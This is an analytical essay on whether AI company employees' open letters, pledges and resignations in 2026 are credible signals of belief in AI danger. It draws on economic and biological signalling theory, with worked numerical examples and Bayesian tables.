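# Open letters, resignations and forgone pay as signals of commitment among AI company employees

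## The claim that signing is free, and the acts it compares

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI, two months before he would have owned any of the company's shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

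Signing an open letter and resigning are both signals in the economist's sense, because other people use them to infer something they cannot observe, in this case how strongly a person believes that AI is dangerous. Critics of the letters hold that only resigning should count as evidence of that belief, because people who sign give up nothing.

In the strongest version of the claim, an employee who thinks her company may cause a catastrophe signs a letter of warning. She keeps her job and salary, and her shares gain value as the company's models improve. A colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense may sign too, because his friends are signing, the letter makes his work sound important, and nobody will ask anything further of him. An outsider who sees both names cannot tell which of the two believes the warning. Economists call this pooling (believers and non-believers act alike), and they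 call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. To tell the two employees apart, the outsider needs a costly signal, an act that only the believer would think worth the sacrifice, and giving up pay is the obvious candidate.

The claim is forceful largely because the professed danger is so great. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, asked why anyone would make something they thought had a 25%, or even a 5%, chance of wiping out their species. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. A salary is small compared with human extinction, so a person who professes this danger but won't give up their salary invites suspicion.

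The wording of the July statement also supports the critic's case. Mowshowitz admires the statement, but he explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the risks or believing that it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within about a day, so their staff did not end up at odds with their employers. A less favorable essay, *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, welcomed the request for a "pause button" but attributed its appeal mainly to how hard it was to object to.

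### The acts

Signing an open letter means putting one's name to words that somebody else wrote. If the name is public, present and future employers can hold it against the signatory, and anyone can compare her later conduct with what she signed. They can't do this if she signs anonymously, although the organisers may have verified where she works. Some cases fall in between. One OpenAI employee appears on the July list as "roon", the handle his readers know. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the handle.

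Signing even a bland text can carry a small risk. Smith explained in *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)* that he refused to sign the July 2026 statement by economists on AI because he expected its authors to follow it with specific policies, and the public would link him to those policies whether or not he had endorsed them. Calling signing "free" is therefore a slight exaggeration, though a fair one for most signatories of most letters.

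Pledging is promising to do something later, such as giving away shares or leaving if the company crosses some line. People who pledge give up nothing until they have to keep the promise. If the pledge is revocable, meaning they can withdraw it without legal penalty, they may never give up anything.

An employee who speaks against her employer does so alone and in her own words. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported this in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, along with similar remarks by another team leader, Samuel Marks, who added that he was speaking in a personal capacity.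 Both men were still employed when they made these remarks.

Refusing work ranges from one person declining a project to a strike. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the American law in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026). Two or more workers who act together are engaged in "concerted activity", and their employer may not fire them for organising or striking over workplace conditions. They may also strike over a safety issue unrelated to the workplace, but then their employer may fire them. Alexander thinks protection from firing matters little, since top researchers are hard to replace. He imagines researchers jointly refusing an order to switch to a model design that is harder to monitor.

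*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models a quieter kind of refusal, in which a worker keeps up his output but withholds what an AI system would need to learn his job. This may slow the company down, but it is useless as a signal because it only works while nobody can see it.

Employees who resign stop contributing to their company's work, and they can leave quietly or publicly. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined the label "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" for a view he opposes. Part of that view is that worried employees should quit whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its rivals.

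Giving up pay or shares is also a separate act, though people often treat it as the same thing as resigning. Some researchers can resign and still keep a fortune, while others can give one away without leaving their jobs. How much money a researcher loses by resigning depends on when they leave and what their contracts say.

### How AI companies pay, and what leaving costs

The salary is the simple part. It stops when the employee leaves, and for a researcher in demand another one starts soon after.

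A company typically grants a new employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, and hands them over in instalments under a vesting schedule, often lasting four years. Vested shares belong to the employee, who loses any unvested shares by leaving. Most schedules start with a minimum period, known as a cliff, during which nothing vests. A one-year cliff is common in American technology companies, but Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's was six months.

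Employees who own shares in a private company can't easily turn them into cash, because the shares have no public market and the company usually restricts whom employees may sell to. They can sell if the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price and the company decides who can take part. They can also sell if the company lists on the stock market, usually after a waiting period of some months, and then they can sell to anyone. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. By September, Nolan reported, its valuation could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic listed on 19 November, the day of Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Employees therefore signed the July letter while holding shares they would soon be able to sell.

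A company may also ask a departing employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. If the contract makes vested shares or access to tender offers conditional on that promise, a leaver who wants to speak risks property she already owns. OpenAI's exit papers caused a public scandal in 2024 for this reason. The company said afterwards that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

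Suppose Ana joins a private AI company for $300,000 a year plus a grant of 4,800 shares worth $100 each. The shares vest over four years at 100 a month, except that the first 600 vest together at the end of the sixth month. Assume the share price never changes.

| Ana resigns after | Shares kept | Value kept | Shares forfeited | Value forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | $0 | 4,800 | $480,000 |
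| 6 months | 600 | $60,000 | 4,200 | $420,000 |
| 30 months | 3,000 | $300,000 | 1,800 | $180,000 |
| 48 months | 4,800 | $480,000 | 0 | $0 |

By leaving after four months instead of waiting two more for the vesting cliff, Ana gave up 600 shares worth $60,000 and $50,000 in salary, or $110,000 in total. A newspaper could truthfully write that she gave up $480,000, but she would have had to work another 44 months to collect it. The $110,000 is the better number for judging how badly she wanted to leave, since she could have had it by keeping quiet and doing eight more weeks of the work she objected to.

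Either figure shrinks if she has another job to go to. A rival that matches her salary and gives her a new grant makes up most of the loss. Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* listed podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but added that none of this invalidates the warnings.

A rising share price increases both what Ana gives up by resigning and what she keeps. At $400 a share, leaving after 30 months means forfeiting $720,000 and keeping $1.2 million, so a friend could cite the first figure to show her sacrifice and an enemy could cite the second to show her gain. The exit agreement can also reverse the usual ranking of the acts by making public criticism more expensive than resigning. With the price back at $100, resigning after 30 months costs her $180,000 in unvested shares. If her contract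 lets the company cancel the vested shares of a former employee who criticises it, a single public post puts another $300,000 at risk.

### Sincerity, correctness and follow-through

The claim that a signature shows nothing is unclear about what the signature was supposed to show. People who argue about these letters tend not to separate whether the signatory is sincere, whether their belief is correct, and whether they will act on it.

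Sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but other evidence exists. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointed out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. They would not have adopted the belief to raise the price of shares that did not exist yet. This argument is strong for founders but much weaker for an engineer who joined last year. For ordinary staff, private conversations are more relevant. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon's post, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was what they had all been saying, only now in public. Colleagues can pose for one another too, so this is weaker evidence than a dated record from before they had money at stake, but it does count against the idea that the fear is a show for outsiders.

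A sacrifice is almost no evidence that the belief behind it is correct. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gave Coxon the benefit of the doubt but rejected his conclusion, arguing that language models have no mind and cannot decide anything. Big Technology accepted that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe in the danger, but called their percentages guesswork. Neither objection would be weaker if Coxon had forfeited ten times as much. People have given up fortunes, and their lives, for false beliefs. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to look at the arguments, at how the systems behave, and perhaps at the opinions of experts who own no shares in AI companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly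 permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. These are still opinions, but company pay does not explain them.

Follow-through, meaning later conduct that matches what a person said, depends on what else the person believes. Smith answered his own question by suggesting that someone building AI may expect others to build it anyway, or may hope that it will make him immortal. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* added that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe from a distance. These reasons may be mistaken, and they are convenient for people on large salaries. But someone who believes them can sincerely fear AI and still work on it without contradiction, so keeping the job does not by itself prove that the fear is insincere.

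Doubts about whether a signatory will follow through are easily mistaken for doubts about their sincerity. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) observed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory of the July letter, was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also wrote that Amodei was right about the harm a commercial race can do, and that it was good he was saying so. He objected that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled, and that the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself. This is a prediction about follow-through, and it could prove correct even if Amodei is sincere.

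Testing whether signers followed through requires knowing what they signed. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a pause, and they did not promise to quit either. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. It would be strange to call him a hypocrite for still working at Google.

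A signatory could act on such a request by, for example, briefing legislators, working on methods for verifying that rival companies and countries keep to an agreed pace, or backing a suitable bill against her employer's wishes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, so readers can check whether his own company does. Lobbying to weaken such a bill would count against a signatory. So would doing nothing for two years, at least for someone with Schulman's influence.

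Amodei's record since July gives mixed evidence about whether he meant his signature. In *AI #197* Mowshowitz noted a new essay in which Amodei set out what AI legislation should include, together with steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Some weeks earlier, in *AI #191*, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been taking around Congress, and judged it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Comparing those two bills is a better way to judge Amodei's sincerity than asking whether he sold his shares.

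Letters addressed to an employer are easier to score than letters addressed to a government. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff urged their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). If the company gives in to the Pentagon, each signatory immediately faces a decision about her own work. A request to a government doesn't force such a decision. The government may ignore a signatory even if she does everything in her power, so a fair assessment has to consider her efforts, not the result.

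## Theory: when a sacrifice proves belief

The demand that worried employees prove their belief by giving something up is an informal version of a theory about job applicants. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't see how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring her, so he has to guess from what he can observe. Spence used "indices" for attributes she can't change, such as her age, and "signals" for those she can change with money or effort, such as her education.

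A service record also counts as an index, because nobody can alter it afterwards. The warnings that the heads of AI companies gave before they had companies count for the same reason. An employee without such a record who wants outsiders to believe her today needs a signal.

### Spence's model

In Spence's example, workers in the low group each produce 1 unit of value for the employer, and workers in the high group each produce 2. A unit of education costs a low-group worker 1 and a high-group worker half as much. These costs include time and mental effort as well as money, so a quick student can earn the same diploma with less time and effort. Education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

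The employer guesses that everyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, belongs to the high group, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Studying beyond y\*, or stopping short of it, doesn't raise a worker's pay, so each worker either reaches y\* exactly or doesn't study at all. A low-group worker ends up with 1 if she doesn't study and 2 − y\* if she does, so she doesn't study if y\* is more than 1. A high-group worker ends up with 1 if she doesn't study and 2 − y\*/2 if she does, so she studies if y\* is less than 2.

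Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If it is 1.5, a low-group worker who studied would keep only 0.5, while a high-group worker would keep 1.25. The employer's guess is then right about everyone he hires, so he has no reason to change it.

Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the high group spend more without sorting the workers any better. High-group workers might even prefer an employer who ignored education. If the groups are equally large, he would pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than any high-group worker keeps after paying for her education.

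An act can require a sacrifice and still be uninformative, though. Suppose the requirement is only 0.4, and the employer believes that people who fall short of it are all low-group, while those who reach it are a mixture of both groups. If the groups are equally large, he pays everyone who reaches it 1.5. After subtracting the burden of studying, a low-group worker is left with 1.1 and a high-group worker with 1.3, both more than the 1 they would get without studying. Everyone therefore studies, and the employer can't tell the groups apart.

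A signal also requires an available act of the right size. Spence pointed out that if workers could buy education only in lumps of 1 or 3 units, 3 would cost the high group too much and 1 wouldn't set them apart from the low group. An AI company employee has the same problem if she can only sign a letter, which means giving up almost nothing, or resign, which would be financially ruinous.

The comparison with AI employees fails in one respect. Spence's employer eventually sees what each worker produces and can correct his guess, but nobody can measure how sincerely a former AI researcher believed in the danger. If the public reads too much into resignations or too little into signatures, the mistake may therefore last a long time.

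### Animals that handicap themselves

Biologists have a parallel theory, the handicap principle, which the zoologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) summarizes it as the idea that signals reduce an animal's chances of survival, and that high-quality individuals can bear this more easily. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave the idea a mathematical form. Grafen uses the example of an antelope that jumps high while fleeing from a lion. Jumping slows it down, which is more dangerous for a weak antelope than for a strong one, so the lion may do better to chase another. Grafen offered this only as a possible explanation of the jumping. His main proof concerns males that advertise their quality to females. If the females' way of judging males is stable, they must on average be judging correctly, advertising must be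 harmful in itself, and a little more of it must harm a worse male more, relative to what he gains from a better assessment.

Many biologists took this to mean that signals are honest because sending them harms honest animals. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) argues that this is a misreading, and that Grafen misread his own model. It holds that signals are honest because cheating would do an animal more harm than good, and that harm to honest animals is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since Grafen also insisted that a signal that harmed good and bad males equally wouldn't work. But the correction matters a good deal for the claim about open letters, because a sincere employee's act can inform outsiders without hurting her at all, provided that it would have hurt an insincere colleague who copied it.

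### A million dollars in shares

Suppose Beth and Carl work at the same AI company. Beth is convinced that AI is dangerous, and Carl isn't. Beth would pay up to $1.2 million to have outsiders believe her warning is sincere, because she thinks it might help prevent a disaster. Carl would pay up to $100,000 for the same reputation for sincerity, because it would please his friends and flatter him.

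Signing a letter costs Beth and Carl $10,000 each, counting the small risk of annoying a future employer. If outsiders believed everyone who signed, Beth's net gain would be $1.19 million and Carl's would be $90,000. Both would therefore sign, so outsiders would be wrong to believe every signatory.

Carl may keep signing even after outsiders become more sceptical. Suppose three in ten employees are convinced, and outsiders give each signatory a 30% chance of being sincere and each non-signatory no chance. If the value of being believed shrinks in proportion, a signature is now worth $360,000 to Beth and $30,000 to Carl. Both amounts still exceed $10,000, so everyone signs, and outsiders learn nothing from a signature beyond what they already knew about the workforce. This is the same pooling as when all of Spence's workers bought the same education.

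Now suppose the act is giving up $1 million in shares. Beth would gain $200,000 on balance and Carl would lose $900,000, so only Beth does it, and outsiders who believe her are right.

Write *c* for the cost of the act, *B*₁ for what being believed is worth to the convinced employee and *B*₀ for what it is worth to the unconvinced one. Carl abstains if *c* is greater than *B*₀. Beth acts if *c* is no greater than *B*₁. The act separates them when both things are true:

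*B*₀ < *c* ≤ *B*₁

In the example, any sacrifice of more than $100,000 and at most $1.2 million proves belief. Giving up $150,000 proves it as well as giving up $1 million, because Carl wouldn't do either. Ana, the employee who resigned two months before her shares began to vest, gave up $110,000 in shares and salary, which is just enough. If a new salary had covered $20,000 of that, her loss would have been $90,000, which is too little to prove belief.

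There is also an upper limit, above which even believers won't make the sacrifice, and critics who ask for ever larger sacrifices tend to forget it. If the company's share price rises until resigning costs Beth $1.5 million, she stays, although she is as frightened as before. A boom in AI shares can therefore reduce the number of believers who resign without changing anyone's beliefs. But the boom also makes believers richer, which encourages resignations because they can afford to lose more.

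Beth and Carl give up the same amount but value being believed differently, whereas Spence's workers all want the same pay rise but give up different amounts to get it. Either difference is enough for a sacrifice to separate the convinced from the unconvinced, and Számadó and colleagues note that biologists have models of both kinds. If both the loss and the gain can vary between employees, the act separates them when the unconvinced employee would lose more than she gains and the convinced one would lose no more than she gains.

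Real employees probably differ in both ways. If Beth dreads going to work each morning, leaving is a smaller sacrifice for her than for Carl, and Spence's definition of cost is broad enough to include such feelings. A person who expects a catastrophe within ten years also has less use for shares she can't sell for five years.

Beth's choice can be a signal even if she doesn't intend it as one. Spence remarked that a student need not think of herself as signalling, and Beth may just want a clear conscience. If that is worth $1.2 million to her and $100,000 to Carl, outsiders can draw the same conclusion from what she does.

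### Four ways for the test to fail

The example works because Beth and Carl differ only in their belief. Outsiders can't assume that about real employees. The table changes one circumstance at a time and keeps the price at $1 million in shares. Amounts are in millions of dollars. "Gain" includes everything the employee gets by acting, and "felt cost" is what the loss amounts to for her, including any harm she thinks she would do.

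| Employee | Gain | Felt cost | Gives up the shares? | Outsiders' mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced, ordinary | 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes | None |
| Unconvinced, ordinary | 0.1 | 1.0 | No | None |
| Unconvinced, very rich | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes | False positive |
| Unconvinced, with fame or a better job ahead | 1.05 | 1.0 | Yes | False positive |
| Convinced, can't afford it | 1.2 | 1.5 | No | False negative |
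| Convinced, thinks leaving does harm | 1.2 | 2.5 | No | False negative |

Suppose Carl joined early and owns $100 million in shares. He would miss $1 million about as much as his colleagues would miss $50,000, so he would gain by giving it up for a reputation he values as much as they value $100,000. Grafen described the same problem among animals: if some males can advertise with much less effort than others of the same quality, they will advertise more than their quality deserves, and the females can't tell. He also recorded Zahavi's view that what an animal gives up is a clue to what the signal means. An animal that wastes energy shows that it has energy. By the same reasoning, a person who gives away money shows first of all that he has money. Outsiders should ask what share of his wealth he gave up, because a gift of 1% doesn't distinguish a rich believer from a rich sceptic.

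Carl might also gain from a rival company's offer of a new grant and a publisher's offer of a book deal, together worth $950,000 to him. Adding the $100,000 he gets from being believed, he comes out $50,000 ahead. Spence mentioned in a footnote that an education may bring other returns, such as status, and that these should be counted as benefits. Outsiders can subtract a published salary or book deal from the sacrifice, but they can't easily subtract an offer they don't know about. A bored employee who was about to leave anyway also gives up less than he seems to.

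A false negative occurs when a believer doesn't make the sacrifice. Beth may support a large family, or her right to live in the country may depend on her job. Losing $1 million would hurt her as much as losing $1.5 million would hurt a single citizen with savings, so she stays, and outsiders can't tell her apart from Carl. She could still distinguish herself by giving up $200,000, which she could spare but Carl wouldn't sacrifice.

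Making resignation cheaper doesn't help if Beth thinks leaving would make things worse. Say she leads a safety team and expects the company to replace her with somebody careless. She values the resulting harm at $1.5 million, on top of the $1 million in shares. Even if she could keep every share, she would stay, because the harm outweighs the $1.2 million she gains from being believed. If she became more afraid of AI, she might see more harm in leaving and become less likely to resign, so resigning is a poor test of her belief. Giving away $1 million and keeping her job would be a better test, since it would cost Carl as much as resigning would and wouldn't harm her team.

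How much these failures matter depends on how common they are. In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, 30 are convinced. Twenty of those 30 stay because they can't afford to leave or think leaving would do harm, and two of the 70 unconvinced employees leave because they are rich or have better offers. Ten of the 12 people who leave are convinced, so learning that someone left should raise an outsider's estimate that he is convinced from 30% to 83%. Of the 88 who stay, 20 are convinced, so learning that someone stayed should lower the estimate only to 23%.

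With these invented numbers, a sacrifice is good evidence of belief, and the lack of one is weak evidence against it. Critics who treat a kept job as proof of insincerity are relying on the weak inference. If 25 of the 30 convinced employees left, staying would be strong evidence against belief, because only 5 of the remaining 73 employees would be convinced. If a rival company was hiring aggressively, so that ten unconvinced employees left alongside ten convinced ones, someone who resigned would have a 50% chance of being convinced. That is higher than the 30% for all employees, but it is not proof.

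### Paying now or arranging to pay later

Giving up shares is expensive immediately, whatever happens next. A person can also make herself believable by arranging to suffer later if she breaks her word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes these two methods in the behaviour of state leaders. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive from the start, or tie his hands by making a commitment in front of a domestic audience that will punish him if he backs down. According to *International Institutions* (Martin 2010), writers on international relations had often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated them. People who argue about AI employees make the same mistake when they treat a pledge to quit as a small version of quitting.

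Suppose Beth publicly promises to resign if her company releases a model that fails a certain safety test, and people think there is a one-in-four chance that it will. Beth would resign in that case anyway, so the promise doesn't leave her worse off. Carl intends to stay whatever happens. If he makes the same promise to gain $100,000 worth of reputation, he faces a one-in-four chance of having to break it. The penalty for breaking it must exceed $400,000 to deter him, so that his expected loss is greater than the $100,000 he gains.

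Here a sincere person can prove herself without any additional sacrifice, as Számadó and colleagues' argument implies. But the penalty for breaking the promise has to be real. Online embarrassment is unlikely to matter as much to Carl as losing $400,000, so he may need to have put money at risk in a contract. A remote or vague condition weakens the promise further. If the company has only a 5% chance of failing the test, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million. Carl could escape that penalty by resigning and losing $1 million in shares, so he can safely make the promise. If nobody can agree on whether the company has crossed the line, there is effectively no penalty. The July 2026 letter contained no promise to resign, so it didn't bind its signers in this way.

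In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. An employee who ties her hands runs a comparable risk, because she may have to resign when she could have done more good by staying. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his models doesn't seem to rule it out in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered a model in which leaders can bluff. He observed that a leader who mobilises troops pays for it whatever happens and also improves his chances of winning a war. A public resignation can also combine the two methods, because the employee loses her unvested shares immediately and will look foolish if she joins a rival lab a year later.

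Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted costs by when a person incurs them and whether they depend on what the person does afterwards, and found two types that Fearon had left out. Instalment costs come in the future, regardless of what the person does later. A researcher who leaves for a charity and accepts lower pay for years incurs them, although outsiders have to guess whether she will stay there. Reducible costs come now, but the person can recover them by doing what she said she would. Quek's example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. An employee who rents a flat in another city before warning her manager that she may resign has done something similar, since the rent is wasted only if she stays.

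Quek then asked 1,707 American adults to judge whether an imaginary country would carry out a threat of war. When the cost was sunk, tied to later conduct or payable in instalments, only a high cost made the threat more credible than no cost at all. A reducible cost raised credibility even when it was low. These results measure what an audience believes, which can be wrong, but they suggest that visibly preparing to leave might persuade people at a lower cost than giving money away.

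### The price at the moment of decision

Beth has to decide whether to give up her shares before she knows what they will be worth. Suppose they have a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 million and will otherwise be worthless. Ignoring her attitude to risk, she is giving up an expected $1 million. If the company collapses a month later, she will have lost nothing in hindsight, but outsiders can learn as much from her decision as they could before the collapse, because Carl wouldn't have given up the same chance.

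The opposite mistake is to overstate what the person who left gave up. Suppose Carl gives up share options that he and everyone else value at $50,000, and the company's value then rises a hundredfold. Newspapers report that he gave up $5 million for his principles. But when he left, he was giving up $50,000 for a reputation worth $100,000 to him, and any unconvinced colleague might have done the same.

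The same rule applies to threats that an employer never carries out. If an employee refuses to sign a non-disparagement agreement and seriously expects to lose $1 million in vested shares as a result, her refusal is equally strong evidence of her beliefs whether the company takes the shares or backs down. If a company lawyer had already told her that the company would never enforce the clause, she was risking very little.

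Grafen made a similar point about animals' threat displays. A display does the sender little harm if the opponent flees and great harm if he attacks, so the receiver has to judge it by its average harm, estimated from what the sender is likely to know. Grafen thought the skill lay in choosing displays that are safer than they look. Carl could do this if he knew, before anyone outside the company did, that investors were about to cut its valuation by 95%. He could give up shares with a published value of $1 million, knowing that they were worth $50,000. Evolution limits such bluffing among animals because those that are fooled too often leave fewer offspring, but misjudging Carl has no such consequence for a newspaper reader.

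### Why sincerity isn't correctness

The separation condition doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Beth values being believed at $1.2 million because of what she thinks will happen, so she would give up the same shares even if she were wrong. A diploma can inform Spence's employer about productivity because productive workers can get one more easily, but giving up shares is no cheaper if AI really is dangerous.

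Grafen remarked that he can't signal his own quality if he doesn't know it. Beth knows what she believes, so she can signal that. But giving up more can't show that her belief is true, because she has no separate knowledge of whether it is.

A large sacrifice might even be a slight reason for caution about the belief behind it. Suppose a thousand employees study the same evidence and reach different estimates of the danger, each with some error. Those with the highest estimates will tend to give up the most, and they are also more likely than the others to have overestimated the danger. An outsider who listened only to employees who had made large sacrifices would therefore hear honest estimates that were, on average, too high.

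An employee's sincerity can still help outsiders judge the danger if the employee has seen something they haven't. For example, an engineer might resign after an internal test and say that the results frightened her. If she gave up $1 million to say so, outsiders can largely rule out that she is inventing her fear to get attention. They still need to find out what the test measured and whether other engineers who saw the results were frightened too.

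## Theory: when a cheap statement still informs

Beth had to give up shares to stand out from Carl because both wanted outsiders to believe they were sincerely worried. When speakers want different things from a listener, words alone can be enough to tell them apart.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, with two positions to fill. An able person would enjoy the demanding position and be bored by the easy one. A less able person would manage the easy position but find the demanding one stressful. Rayco can't see how able Sally is, but it can ask her, and she has no reason to lie because a lie would land her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays so well that she would want it whatever her ability, Rayco can't learn her ability from her answer, and she needs something like Spence's diploma to prove it.

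Cheap talk requires no sacrifice from the speaker, but it can still have serious consequences because listeners act on it. Farrell and Rabin call a statement "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then.

Whether an employee's warning passes this test depends on what the listeners will do about it. If they will only admire Carl for signing, he wants them to believe him whether or not he is worried. Suppose instead that they might pass a law that slows AI development and halves the value of his $2 million in shares. If his signature raises the chance of such a law by one in 10,000, he can expect to lose $100, far less than the $100,000 that a reputation for sincerity is worth to him. A chief scientist with $100 million in shares, whose name raises the chance by one in 100, can expect to lose $500,000. If she values admiration no more than Carl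 does, her signature is good evidence that she wants the law, even though the act of signing cost her nothing. She might want it for a bad reason, such as hurting a rival company.

Lohmann (1993), in *Information, Access and Contributions*, found a similar pattern in a model of lobbying. Groups whose interests match those of a policymaker's constituents are heard for free and tell the truth, while groups whose interests conflict with the constituents' have to pay to be believed.

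### Vaguer as interests diverge

Speakers and listeners usually have interests that only partly align. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in such cases. In their model, the speaker knows a number that the listener doesn't, and in equilibrium she reveals only the range it falls in. The listener can learn more when the two have closer preferences.

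Suppose Dana, an AI researcher, privately scores the danger from AI between 0 and 100, and a government official thinks every score is equally likely. He wants precautions that fit her true score. She is more cautious and wants precautions that fit a score 10 points higher, but not far beyond that. He knows this about her.

Dana can't credibly give an exact score. If the official believed her number, she would add 10 to it, and if he subtracted 10 to correct for that, she would add 20. But she can credibly say "low" when her score is under 30 and "high" when it is over 30. He then guesses the middle of the range she names, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If her true score is 20, she would like him to act as if it were 30. Her only way to exaggerate is to say "high", but 65 is further from 30 than 15 is, so she honestly says "low".

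If Dana wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the official would learn nothing from her. If she wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, she could credibly distinguish five ranges, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. The ranges are widest at the top, so her gravest warnings would be the least precise. When a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 12%, a sceptical listener can therefore reject the figure and still reasonably conclude that she thinks the danger is considerable.

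The official could also ignore Dana completely. She would then have no reason to choose her words carefully, so he would be right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always possible. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In practice, they argue, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A critic who dismisses every signature because signing requires no sacrifice hasn't asked why the signers would want to be believed.

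### When lying hurts a little

Carl has so far lied without any discomfort, but most people feel some. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. This cost can be a penalty for getting caught, the effort of faking evidence, or a plain dislike of lying, which experimenters have observed in people who could have lied without penalty. The cost rises with the size of the lie.

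Almost everyone in the model still exaggerates, but listeners expect this and are right on average. If researchers habitually doubled their estimates of the danger, listeners would take an honest 10% to mean 5%, and a researcher who believed 10% would have to say 20% to convey her view. Listeners can still tell speakers with lower estimates apart, but speakers with the highest estimates all make the strongest claims available, so listeners can't fully tell them apart. The worse lying is for the speaker, the less people exaggerate and the more listeners learn.

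Even a modest dislike of lying can make signatures informative. In the earlier case, if the company had 100 employees, 30 would be convinced of the danger and all 100 would sign.

Now suppose that signing a warning he doesn't believe bothers each unconvinced employee as much as losing $40,000. With the $10,000 career risk, signing costs him the equivalent of $50,000. That is half of what he would pay to be fully believed, so signing is worthwhile only if outsiders think a signatory has at least a 50% chance of being sincere. About 30 of the 70 unconvinced employees therefore sign alongside the 30 convinced ones. If more did, that chance would fall below 50% and signing would no longer be worthwhile for them. A signature now raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that an employee is convinced from 30% to 50%. If lying bothered the unconvinced as much as losing more than $90,000, none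 would sign, and a signature would prove that the employee was convinced. The convinced employees bear no extra cost in either case, because they aren't lying.

### What outsiders can infer from a signature or a resignation

Signatures can be informative without meeting the separation condition, which requires that only worried employees act. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an employee who performs an act is worried equal the prior odds multiplied by the share of worried employees who perform it and divided by the share of unworried employees who do.

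In a hypothetical industry with 10,000 employees, 2,000 (20%) are seriously worried about AI. When a letter circulates, 30% of the worried employees (600 people) and 5% of the unworried (400 people) sign it. Because the worried are six times as likely to sign, they make up 60% of the signatories.

If the employers then announce their approval of the letter, signing becomes a way to please the boss, and 20% of the unworried employees sign. A signature now raises the estimate only to 27%. Resigning is much rarer than signing. In a given year, 1% of the worried employees and 0.05% of the unworried resign, a ratio of 20 to 1.

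| Act | Worried people who do it | Unworried people who do it | Chance that someone who does it is worried | Chance that someone who doesn't is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 600 | 400 | 60% | 16% |
| Signing with employers' approval | 600 | 1,600 | 27% | 18% |
| Resigning | 20 | 4 | 83% | 19.8% |

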